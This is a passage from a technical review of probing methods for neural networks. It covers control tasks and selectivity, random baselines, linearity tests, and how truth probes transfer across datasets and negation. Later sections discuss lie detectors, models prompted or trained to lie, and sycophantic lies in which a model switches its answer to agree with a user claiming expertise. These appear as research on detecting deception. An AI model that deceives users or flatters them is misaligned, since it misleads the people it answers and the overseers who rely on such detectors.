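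The gap between trained and untrained networks on grammar became much clearer when Zhang and Bowman gave the probes fewer labelled examples. They also trained probes to identify nearby words, and these probes did best with the untrained network's vectors. The trained networks' advantage on grammar is therefore unlikely to come from making words easier for the probe to memorise.

The random baseline is a fair comparison only if both networks get the same additional training. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* trains the token embeddings in its frozen condition, so it also trains them in the random baseline.

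A single untrained network may also score unusually high or low by chance, so *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) trains probes on 100 random versions of a network and tests whether the pretrained network's score stands out from theirs. In one experiment, only the middle layers passed this test. The study also uses a much smaller language model, Pythia-160M, to repeat one of Gurnee and Tegmark's experiments on the locations of places. A linear probe still reached an $R^2$ of about 0.38 after the embeddings had passed through randomised transformer blocks. Someone who compared that score only with zero might have concluded that the network encoded a rough map of the world.

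However, comparing scores with a random baseline can miss differences between networks, because a probe can get the same score on two networks for different reasons. For example, it might memorise words from one and read grammatical categories from the other.

### Giving each word a random label

Hewitt and Liang designed *control tasks* to measure how easily a probe can memorise. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the 45 used in the real task, keeping the tag frequencies roughly the same. A probe can only get these tags right by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Voita and Titov later borrowed control tasks for their random labels.

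They probed the first layer of ELMo, the recurrent language model from the edge-probing experiments, using about 40,000 training sentences. The table shows the part-of-speech results in percent.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
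| MLP with 1,000 hidden units, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| MLP with a much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The linear probe and the large MLP were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the MLP was far better at memorising random ones. Its extra 0.1 points on the real task may come from its greater capacity. Its 92.8% accuracy on random tags shows that it could have memorised most of the real tags, but not that it did. Even the linear probe learned a large share of the random tags.

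Shrinking the hidden layer, to as few as 10 units, raised selectivity while barely reducing accuracy. Restricting a linear probe to rank 10 works similarly, because the probe has to compress each vector into 10 numbers before predicting one of the 45 tags. A penalty on large weights could also help. Training on fewer sentences helped with parts of speech, presumably because learning a general rule takes fewer examples than memorizing thousands of separate words.

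Dropout, which switches off random activations during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It did not reliably make MLP probes more selective, and stopping training early made little difference when the task was predicting parts of speech. The methods that did work only worked at some settings, so a researcher who wants a selective MLP probe has to search for those settings.

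The second task was to find the word that each word depends on in the sentence's dependency tree. The control task randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of three rules: always choose itself, the first word of the sentence or the last word. Hewitt and Liang compared MLPs with a *bilinear* probe, which scores each pair of words with a weighted sum of the products of their activations. The bilinear probe's accuracy was 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control task. An MLP with one hidden layer reached 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control task, so its selectivity was negative.

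MLPs tuned for selectivity were still among the most accurate probes on this task. Hewitt and Liang suggest that a bilinear probe cannot access some information about syntax. If so, an MLP may be the better choice despite its lower selectivity.

### When equal accuracy hides a difference

Selectivity can also change how researchers compare layers. When predicting parts of speech, the linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second. It reached 96.3% on an untrained recurrent layer on top of ELMo's word vectors. By accuracy alone, the second layer seems slightly worse than the first and hardly better than the untrained one.

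On random tags, however, the probe was right 75.7% of the time with the untrained layer and 65.2% with ELMo's second layer. Words were harder to memorise from the second layer, so the probe probably relied more on grammatical information to reach the same accuracy. The first layer is closer to the word vectors, so its small lead may come from making individual words easier to identify. Voita and Titov's description lengths also clearly separate the trained layers from untrained ones, without a search for a selective probe.

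### Is memorising a fault?

Pimentel and colleagues, who recommend the most accurate probe available, agree that probing needs baselines but object to the design of these control tasks. The tasks give each word a single fixed label, so they look little like real language, where "love" can be a noun or a verb. A lookup table with no learned weights solves them about as well as possible. It returns each word's label from the training data, or the most common label if the word is new. If 5% of the test words are new and the most common label is right for 15% of those, the table's accuracy is 1 − 0.05 × 0.85, or about 96%.

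Hewitt and Liang intended the control task to be solvable only by memorising, so it is not a flaw in itself that a lookup table can solve it. But this limits what low selectivity shows. A lookup table gives "love" the same tag whether it is a noun or a verb, so a probe that tags both uses correctly must be doing something else, however well it memorises random tags.

Pimentel and colleagues also ask why anyone should penalise memorisation, since learning a language includes memorising its words. But when interpreting a probe's results, it matters whether the probe or the network did the memorising. If the probe learned from its training sentences that "dog" is a noun, its success isn't evidence that the network groups "dog" with other nouns.

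The two groups disagree about particular errors. The MLP probe often labelled words like "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural names, while the annotators labelled them as singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP combined separate signs of a plural and of a name into a category that the linear probe could not construct. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP makes fewer errors overall, so relying on the linear probe would mislead researchers more often. Their reply makes sense if the aim is to predict the tags as accurately as possible, but a correct tag that the probe learned to produce on its own is not much help to someone studying how the network arranges its words.

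### The information-theoretic dispute

Pimentel and colleagues' most general objection is that there is no real difference between a representation that encodes a property and a probe that learns to predict it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, defend the distinction by splitting the probe's average loss into three parts:

$$H_q(Z \mid R) = H(Z) - I(Z;R) + \text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)$$

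The first two terms are the property's entropy and its mutual information with the representation. The last term, the KL divergence, is the extra loss caused by the difference between the probe's probabilities $q$ and the true ones $p$. If the entropy is 1 bit and the loss is 0.4 bits, the loss alone can't show whether the representation contains 0.6 bits about the property, all of which the probe uses, or the full 1 bit, of which the probe uses only 0.6.

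Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own baseline, the *control function*, which keeps the real labels but replaces each word's contextual vector with one that depends only on the word. The "gain" is how much the probe's loss falls when it receives the contextual vector instead. For grammatical relations in English, the gain from BERT's vectors over fixed word vectors was 0.55 bits, about 12% of the total uncertainty. The gains in the other ten languages were smaller.

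Zhu and Rudzicz prove that the two baselines are nearly equivalent if both use loss instead of accuracy. For a control task with random labels $C$, the difference in loss is

$$H_q(C \mid R) - H_q(Z \mid R) = I(Z;R) + \text{KL}_{\text{control}} - \text{KL}_{\text{real}} + \text{constant}$$

and the gain contains a similar difference between two KL terms. Both methods are therefore accurate when the probe falls equally far short on the real and the control task. The proof treats the random labels as independent of the representation. Hewitt and Liang's labels are not, because the word determines the label, but the extra term would still be constant as long as every representation under comparison identifies the word.

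Zhu and Rudzicz's experiments support the equivalence of selectivity and gain less well. They trained probes with more than 10,000 combinations of settings on English, French and Spanish, and ranked the settings by each criterion. The rank correlations were only 0.09 to 0.16. They call this high agreement because switching from accuracy to loss within a single method gave similarly low correlations, from 0.06 to 0.18. But a researcher who chooses a probe by one criterion could still easily choose one that scores poorly on the other.

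### Random labels test the network too

Hewitt and Liang treat accuracy on random labels as a measure of the probe's own ability. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, found that this accuracy also depends heavily on the network. They froze GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained a series of vectors to place in front of each sentence so that the model, rather than a separate classifier, would predict the word's tag as its next token. The table compares this method with ordinary probes, in percent.

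| Method | Trained, real tags | Trained, random tags | Untrained, real tags | Untrained, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP probe | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Logistic regression probe | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

On the trained network, prompting has the lowest selectivity of the three methods, at 19.80 points, compared with 40.81 for logistic regression. But it looks like the best method by the random baseline, because its accuracy on the untrained network was barely above the 12.58% achieved by always guessing the most common tag. All three methods were much worse at learning random tags from the untrained network than from the trained one, which suggests that random tags don't test only the probe.

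However, the comparison with an untrained network may make prompting look better than it is. An ordinary probe does its own computation on the vectors, whereas prompting relies on the network to process the trained prompt, and a network with random weights may be unable to do that. Li and colleagues do not determine the cause.

Selectivity can be negative even for a property that a network encodes. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) probed two language models throughout training for a word's depth in the dependency tree and the length of its link to the word it depends on. At every stage, the probes did better on random labels than on the real ones. Random labels depend only on the word, which is easy to read from the vectors, while the real labels depend on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity still rose steadily during training, so its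 changes were more informative than its sign.

The control is also unnecessary when no word appears in both the training and the test data, because memorised labels don't help with new words. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) makes this argument for its probes of how language models count characters. Calculating selectivity anyway can make results look better than they are. For short word sequences that differ between training and test data, *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* reports negative $R^2$ on the random labels, so the selectivity is higher than the real probe's score.

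Simple overfitting is a different problem, and testing the probe on new examples is enough to reveal it. Among the cases in which an MLP probe had learned its training data, *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) attributes 72% to memorisation. In those cases, the correct answer was among the probe's top ten guesses for fewer than 10% of the test examples. The study credits a control task with catching such probes, but their low test scores already reveal the problem. Control tasks are needed when the memorised items appear again in the test data.

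### Controls for reasoning steps

In a long sequence, a probe may be able to memorise labels by their position. *Refit the Probe* (2026) checks for this by exchanging whole series of labels between sequences, which keeps any link between position and label but breaks the link between content and label. On a parity task, which has two possible answers, control probes trained on the exchanged labels stayed within 0.2 points of 50% accuracy. The real probes were at least 99.97% accurate, so position did not explain their success.

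Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, probed for a property that varies with token position. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B write out their reasoning before answering. For each token of the reasoning, they copied the model's vector into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately. They labelled the vector "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not. Linear probes predicted these labels on new questions with an average AUROC of 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen over 25 tasks.

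Vectors from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones. A probe could therefore do well just by estimating a vector's position in the reasoning. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained two kinds of control probe to measure this. For the first, they gave each position a random label and used the same label for every question. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, so each position kept its true success rate but the labels no longer matched the questions.

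| Labels | Llama-3.1-8B (AUROC) | Qwen-2.5-7B (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.836 | 0.796 |
| Random label for each position | 0.615 | 0.599 |
| Real labels shuffled within each position | 0.552 | 0.532 |

The shuffled labels are the more relevant control because they show how well a probe can do using only the success rates of the positions, which is barely better than guessing. All 50 probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. The smallest margin was 0.04, for Qwen on questions about causes, where the probe trained on the real labels scored only 0.52.

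These controls don't rule out every shortcut. If vectors from easy questions tend to recover the answer at any position, a probe could do well by recognising easy questions. Shuffling labels between questions removes this clue from the control task but not from the real one.

### Linear decoding from random features

*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) shows that even a linear probe can succeed when the network lacks the structure described by the *linear representation hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, a network encodes each concept as a direction, and a vector is roughly the sum of the directions for the concepts present. Many researchers take a linear probe's success as support for the hypothesis.

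The argument rests on a classical theorem about random features. Suppose each activation is a random function of the input, drawn from a sufficiently rich family, and the property depends smoothly enough on the input. With enough activations, there is a high probability that some weighted sum of them predicts the property as accurately as desired. This is a bit like drawing a curve by adding up many random waves of different heights. The number of activations that guarantees a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of properties, and it doubles when the permitted squared error is halved. The theorem doesn't cover how many labelled examples it takes to find suitable weights.

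Kutluozen and colleagues tested this on a small network whose input was 256 fixed random waves computed from two hidden numbers. When the network had about 100 units, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly before any training. So even with a linear probe, a near-perfect score was not evidence that the network had learned anything.

They therefore distinguish two cases. In what they call a *linear world model*, most of the variation in the vectors follows the chosen properties, or factors, in straight lines. In the other case, the vectors form a large, curved structure, and the factors are among the many quantities that a weighted sum could read from it. They propose three tests to tell the two cases apart.

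*Reverse predictivity* turns the probe around and predicts the vector from the factors. If $f$ is the network's vector, $\bar{f}$ its average and $\hat{f}$ the best linear prediction from the factors, then

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \hat{f}\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert f - \bar{f}\rVert^2}$$

Suppose a representation has 100 activations with equal variance. Two of them match two independent factors, one each, and the other 98 are unrelated to either factor. An ordinary probe predicts both factors perfectly from the activations, so its $R^2$ is 1. The reverse $R^2$, for predicting the activations from the factors, is only 0.02 because the factors explain just 2 of the 100 activations.

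*Spectral concentration* measures how well the factors account for the directions in which the vectors vary most. With 12 independent factors, the researcher takes the 12 directions of greatest variation, rescales them to vary equally, and calculates the average share of their variation that the factors predict.

The remaining test is *transfer*. The researcher trains the probe on pictures in one visual style and tests it on pictures in another. If the network encodes position the same way in both styles, the probe should still work.

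In the small simulation, three networks all had an ordinary $R^2$ of 1.00, but the reverse $R^2$ was about 0.2 for the untrained network, 0.78 for the trained one and 0.99 for the one trained with a strong penalty on large weights. Networks with the same perfect probe score therefore had very different arrangements, even when both were trained.

### How linear is DINOv3?

Kutluozen and colleagues then applied the tests to a smaller version of DINOv3, the self-supervised image network. A program drew 10,000 scenes with four people and two animals, each once as an underwater world and once as a western. The factors were 12 numbers that give the positions of these six figures. For the transfer test, the table gives the correlation between predicted and true positions, because the scale of the vectors changes between styles.

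| Measure | Trained DINOv3 | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary $R^2$, fixed penalty | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| Ordinary $R^2$, penalty chosen by cross-validation | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| Reverse $R^2$ | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Spectral concentration | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| Correlation, same style | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| Correlation, other style | 0.65 | 0.23 |

The first two rows also show that a random baseline can mislead when the probe's penalty isn't tuned. The random network's activations vary much less than the pretrained network's, so a fixed penalty constrains its probe more strongly. Tuning the penalty doubled the score of the random network's probe and shrank the apparent benefit of pretraining by more than half.

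On all these measures, the trained network did better than the random one but fell well short of a linear world model. Twelve factors can explain at most as much variation as the 12 strongest directions do. DINOv3 reached about 31% of that maximum, compared with 4% for random weights. On celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, DINOv3 and CLIP reached 28% to 36%, compared with 7% to 11% for random weights.

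Reverse predictivity is an imperfect sign of learning, though. A linear probe on the pixels of small copies of the drawn scenes had an ordinary $R^2$ of 0.995 and a reverse $R^2$ of 0.17, and the pixels reached 42% of their ceiling. On these measures, the pixels did about as well as DINOv3 or better. On dSprites, a collection of simple shapes, DINOv3 had a reverse $R^2$ of 0.09 and its untrained version 0.61, although the trained network was much better at ordinary decoding. Kutluozen and colleagues explain that an untrained network can stay close to its input, and that a few factors account for much of the variation in such simple pictures.

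A low reverse score can also occur when a network encodes a factor well. A general-purpose network has to represent many other things, and under superposition a factor may have a clear direction even though the representation varies little along it. In the DINOv3 family, larger networks had a higher ordinary $R^2$ on the drawn scenes but a lower reverse $R^2$. The tests measure how much of the representation a set of factors takes up, not whether the network learned them.

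### Calculating a probe from a known structure

In some cases, researchers can show which structure a linear probe reads. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, start from a gap in the linear representation hypothesis. If a vector is just the sum of its concepts, the sequences "2, 7" and "7, 2" get the same vector. Their alternative, an older idea called a *tensor product representation*, combines each item (a "filler") with its place (a "role") before adding:

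$$h = W\,\text{vec}\Big(\sum_i f_i r_i^\top\Big) + b$$

Here $f_i$ is the filler's vector, $r_i$ is the role's vector, "vec" turns a table of numbers into one long vector, and $W$ and $b$ adapt the result to the network. Suppose the fillers 2 and 7 have the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1), and the roles "first place" and "second place" have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). The sequence "2, 7" then gives a table with columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), and "7, 2" reverses the columns. Multiplying the table by the vector for the first place returns the first column, which identifies the first item.

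Zhang and McCoy fitted this formula to small recurrent networks that copy or reverse sequences of six numbers, and to six larger models that process sentences like "the actor will see the chef". They used the fitted formula to calculate the weights of linear probes for each position in the sequence, or for the subject, verb and object. The calculation undoes $W$, picks out one role and compares the result with each filler's vector. Each step is linear, so together they form an ordinary linear probe.

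The calculated probes largely matched the accuracy of the trained ones. This is evidence that the trained probes were not solving the task themselves, because one formula with shared fillers predicts how all of them should work. However, the fitting used the correct items and their places, which is the same information that a probe gets from labels.

The formula also has to predict the network's vectors from their content, as in reverse predictivity. It explained more than 90% of the variation in models built to produce sentence vectors and more than 60% in ordinary language models. Both figures are far above DINOv3's 18%, but the sentences all followed one template and differed only in three words, so the vectors had little else to reflect.

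In some of the small recurrent networks, the trained probes and the calculated probes did badly at the same positions. Yet when Zhang and McCoy replaced the network's vectors with those from the formula, its decoder still produced almost every sequence correctly. The vectors therefore contained the items at those positions in a form the decoder could use but a linear probe could not fully recover.

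## Does a probe trained on one dataset work on another?

A probe's test examples usually come from the same collection as its training examples, so any accidental regularity in the collection appears in both sets, and the probe can score well by relying on it. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) illustrates the problem with cows and camels. If every cow in a set of photographs stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier can tell them apart by the background alone. Testing it on more photographs from the same set won't reveal this, but testing it on a photograph of a cow on a beach will.

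A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a probe was trained on and the data it is later used on. Some shifts harm accuracy more than others. Grammaticality probes often worked on kinds of error that were missing from their training data, but position probes became less accurate when the visual style changed.

In text, a single number can mislead a classifier the way the grass did. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, collected true and false statements on several subjects, including sentences of the form "X is larger than Y". Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained a classifier on the wording of these statements, using only counts of words and short strings of letters and no language model. It was right on 99% of new "larger than" statements. It had probably learned that such a statement is usually true if the first number is high. It was right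 on 0% of statements of the form "X is smaller than Y", where that rule is backwards.

A probe trained on one dataset can fail on another. Marks and Tegmark trained probes for truth on "larger than" statements and tested them on "smaller than" statements. The probe correctly classified 7% of these with activations from Llama-2-13B and 55% with activations from Llama-2-70B. The 7% result is far worse than guessing, which means the 13B probe had found a reliable feature other than truth.

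The wording classifier also helps identify transfer that wording can't explain. It scored 49%, no better than guessing, when trained on both kinds of comparison and tested on statements about the meaning of Spanish words. Marks and Tegmark's probes scored 97% on the same test with both models, so they must have picked up something in the activations that number comparisons and translations share.

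### Truth probes and the word "not"

Truth has become the main test case for transfer, partly because a reliable truth probe could flag false statements in a language model's output. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts, about half of them true. To guard against a probe that relies on accidental features shared by its training and test data, they trained an MLP probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, the average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B and 83% for Llama-2-7B. Asking OPT-6.7B directly whether the statements were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt, gave about 54%.

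The probes did worse on 245 statements generated by OPT-6.7B. The probe on the best layer had an accuracy of 64% and an AUROC of 0.76. Azaria and Mitchell suspected that the probes were labeling any plausible statement as true, so they used 30% of these statements to choose a stricter threshold. Accuracy on the rest was 71%, so part of the drop in accuracy came from a threshold that didn't suit the new statements.

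Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA-30B, and then negated some of the test statements. For example, "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives their probes' percentage accuracy on scientific facts. In the first two columns of results, the training data contained neither scientific facts nor the new negated statements. In the last column, the probes had also trained on the plain facts and on 550 negated statements about companies.

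| Layer (of 60) | Plain facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, with more training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0 | 37.3 | 60.1 |
| 56 | 82.1 | 37.3 | 56.8 |
| 60 | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |

The original probes did worse than chance on negated facts. Testing on a new topic had not revealed the problem because nearly all the statements on every topic were affirmative.

Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that better training data can fully solve this. Researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence, and many properties of those statements nearly coincide with truth. A probe might detect that a statement is true and contains no negation, true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online. Adding negated statements rules out the first possibility, but ruling out all the others would require statements whose labels are open to dispute.

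One way to avoid labels is *Contrast-Consistent Search*, a method that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022. The probe receives a statement and its negation and gives them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true. Training minimises

$$(1 - p^+ - p^-)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small if one of them is close to 0. Burns and colleagues often reached accuracies above 80% with this loss. When Levinstein and Herrmann used the method on simple facts and their negations, the loss was low but accuracy was only 50% to 57%. At the last layer, the probe gave plain statements an average probability of 0.968 and negated ones 0.035. It had learned to detect the word "not", which satisfies both terms of the loss perfectly. Burns and colleagues rescale the vectors to hide the difference between plain and negated statements,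 but the rescaling did not work here.

### Why negation can turn a probe around

According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark accepted that the earlier probes might have found features that merely correlate with truth. They therefore trained probes on statements together with their opposites. A probe trained on plain statements about cities classified 75% of the negated ones correctly with Llama-2-13B and 37% with Llama-2-70B. After training on both plain and negated statements about cities, their probes scored 96% and 99% on negated statements about Spanish words, while Garg's wording classifier scored 50%.

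Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offered an explanation of the failure. They found that two directions are needed to describe how truth affects a model's vectors. Let $\tau$ be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let $p$ be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the vector that depends on truth is then

$$\tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

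The general direction $t_G$ works the same way for statements with and without a "not", while the polarity-dependent direction $t_P$ changes sign when the statement contains one.

Here $\tau$ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p$ is 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. "Paris is in France" is true and plain, so $\tau p$ = 1. "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so $\tau p$ = (−1) × (−1) = 1. In such sentences, the product depends only on whether the city is in the country. A probe that detected only this would classify every plain statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly.

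Suppose we train a difference-of-means probe on plain statements only. Its direction is proportional to $t_G + t_P$. On negated statements, the part of its score that depends on truth is proportional to

$$\tau\,(t_G - t_P)\cdot(t_G + t_P) = \tau\,\big(\lVert t_G\rVert^2 - \lVert t_P\rVert^2\big)$$

The probe therefore works on negated statements if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$, fails if the two are equally long, and gets the answers backwards if $t_P$ is longer. With equal numbers of plain and negated training statements, $t_P$ cancels out and only $t_G$ remains. Only about 3% of the statements in Levinstein and Herrmann's larger training set were negated, which would be too few to change the direction of a probe like this one much, though they used an MLP, so the calculation is only a rough guide. Bürger and colleagues report that a classifier based on their analysis was 94% accurate on simple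 statements and 95% accurate at detecting more complex lies.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined the two directions in all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained linear probes on plain statements about cities. From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new plain statements, but in layers 4 to 10 their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way worked well on both.

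The change fits the formula. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction explained about 38% of the variation related to truth and the general one about 10%. At layer 12, each explained about 33%, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. Bürger and colleagues analysed layer 12, so Poulis and colleagues think the two-direction picture describes a stage in the model's processing. Scores on plain statements were nearly perfect throughout, so they did not reveal this change.

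### Is the model or the layer to blame?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, disagree with Levinstein and Herrmann about why probes fail on negations. Bao and colleagues think the cause is often the language model, because weaker models don't represent truth consistently. They trained four types of probe on eight Llama models' representations of plain statements and tested them on negated statements about the same six topics.

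| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, with or without chat training | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, with or without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with or without chat training | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

From the chat version of Llama-2-13B upwards, the type of probe made hardly any difference. On statements about animals, the probes reached an AUROC of 1.0 with the trained Llama-3.1-8B but only 0.50 to 0.58 when its weights were random, so they did not create the truth direction themselves.

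However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, so the table shows where transfer was better than chance, even if only slightly. They also used only one layer per model, the one where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each group. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in the chat version. Some of that model's failures might disappear a few layers later. The choice of layer is less likely to explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they probed layers near the end of the network. Bao and colleagues' explanation fits those results better, because LLaMA-30B is an older model.

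Small changes other than negation can also impair a probe. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) tests truth probes on altered versions of the same statements, and *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) reports that those probes were sensitive to paraphrases and typos. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that negation and a new source of questions both worsened the probes' performance, but a change of register, such as from formal to everyday language, left the truth direction largely intact.

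### From statements to a model's own answers

In the experiments so far, the model mostly read statements supplied to it. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) instead had models answer questions and trained linear probes to predict whether each answer was correct. The seven datasets covered general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. Probes transferred fairly well between datasets that tested recall of facts, but poorly to or from biology and mathematics.

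They then compared the probes' weights. The *cosine similarity* of two directions is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of probes from Qwen-2.5-7B. Pairs with more similar weights transferred better, with a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounted for about 35% of the variation in transfer.

Training on more tasks did not solve the problem. Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on six datasets and tested it on a seventh, where it did substantially worse than a probe trained on that seventh dataset. They also used labelled answers from the seventh dataset to find the best weighted combination of probes trained on each of the other six. This combination also did worse than the probe trained on the seventh dataset, so the best direction for the new task was not simply a mixture of the others.

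Poulis and colleagues found a similar limit within a single subject. They used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. On lists of five cities, a probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of 0.57, while one trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The longer lists require counting, whereas for two cities a model can check both. But statements with five cities are also longer, and the researchers can't rule out that this contributed to the failure. Transfer between subjects was sometimes surprisingly good. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums like "37 + 15 = 52" had an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple statements about cities.

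The text around a statement can also affect whether a probe transfers. Placing "Is the following correct?" before a statement and "Answer:" after it made the truth direction for simple facts nearly perpendicular to the original one. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), by contrast, a probe trained on bare statements still ranked true statements above false ones in a chat format, with an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.99 for Qwen3-8B. However, the chat format shifted the scores as a whole up or down, so a threshold chosen on bare statements could still misclassify many statements. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses models playing characters who hold false beliefs, and reports that this kind of probe can struggle in chat settings.

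### One truth direction or several?

Azizian and colleagues conclude that models have no universal truth direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that models have both general and local truth directions. Its main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and five types of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical judgements. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others.

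Probes trained on one domain failed almost completely on two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changes its original answer to agree with a user who claims to be an expert. In the other, the model is prompted to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as the lie. Yet a probe trained on all the domains together did well on each one. The study takes this as evidence that a general direction exists and that training on one domain may fail to find it.

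It also looked for local directions. A program found a direction that separated truth from falsehood in all domains, removed it from the vectors, and repeated this several times. It then removed directions shared by some domains. After that, new probes could still classify statements from the domain they were trained on, but their accuracy on the others was close to chance.

The joint probe's success is weaker evidence for a general direction than it may seem. Suppose that one activation shows whether answers to history questions are correct and is always 0 for mathematics, and that another shows whether mathematics answers are correct and is always 0 for history. A probe that adds the two activations will be right on both subjects, although they share no representation of correctness. Azizian and colleagues found something similar when they added up the weights of their seven specialised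 probes. The resulting probe did only slightly worse than the specialised ones, as did a probe trained on all seven datasets. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* also mentions that its general directions may be sums of local ones.

Transfer to a domain missing from training is harder to explain this way. The good transfer among the five types of truth therefore suggests that they share something, and the losses on Azizian and colleagues' held-out tasks suggest that what they share doesn't extend to every kind of answer. The studies also use different data. The study of the five types mostly uses short statements written to be clearly true or false, while Azizian and colleagues use a model's own answers, which can go wrong for different reasons in biology and in arithmetic.

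Another disagreement concerns the comparison of directions. Ordinary cosine similarity gives every activation equal importance, even if it hardly varies in the data. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* weights the comparison of two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

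Two probes with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3) can rank examples almost identically, even though their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 9) / 10 = −0.8. This happens if, for example, the two activations are uncorrelated and the first has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 0.1. The similarity weighted by these variances is then (100 − 0.9) / (100 + 0.9), or about 0.98.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Low cosine similarities like those of Azizian and colleagues are therefore poor evidence that two probes use unrelated information. But the weighted measure is just the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe was trained on that kind of data and is nearly perfect, any probe whose scores closely match its scores will also do well. The measure also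 requires labels from the new dataset, so it can't be used to predict transfer without them.

A model's training can also change how far the directions agree. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction detected the sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the versions of Llama-70B and Llama-8B without chat training, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. *Did You Lie?* found that lie detectors did better on more capable models when a prompt told the model to lie, but became much less accurate when the model had been trained to lie.

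### Grading essays in seven languages

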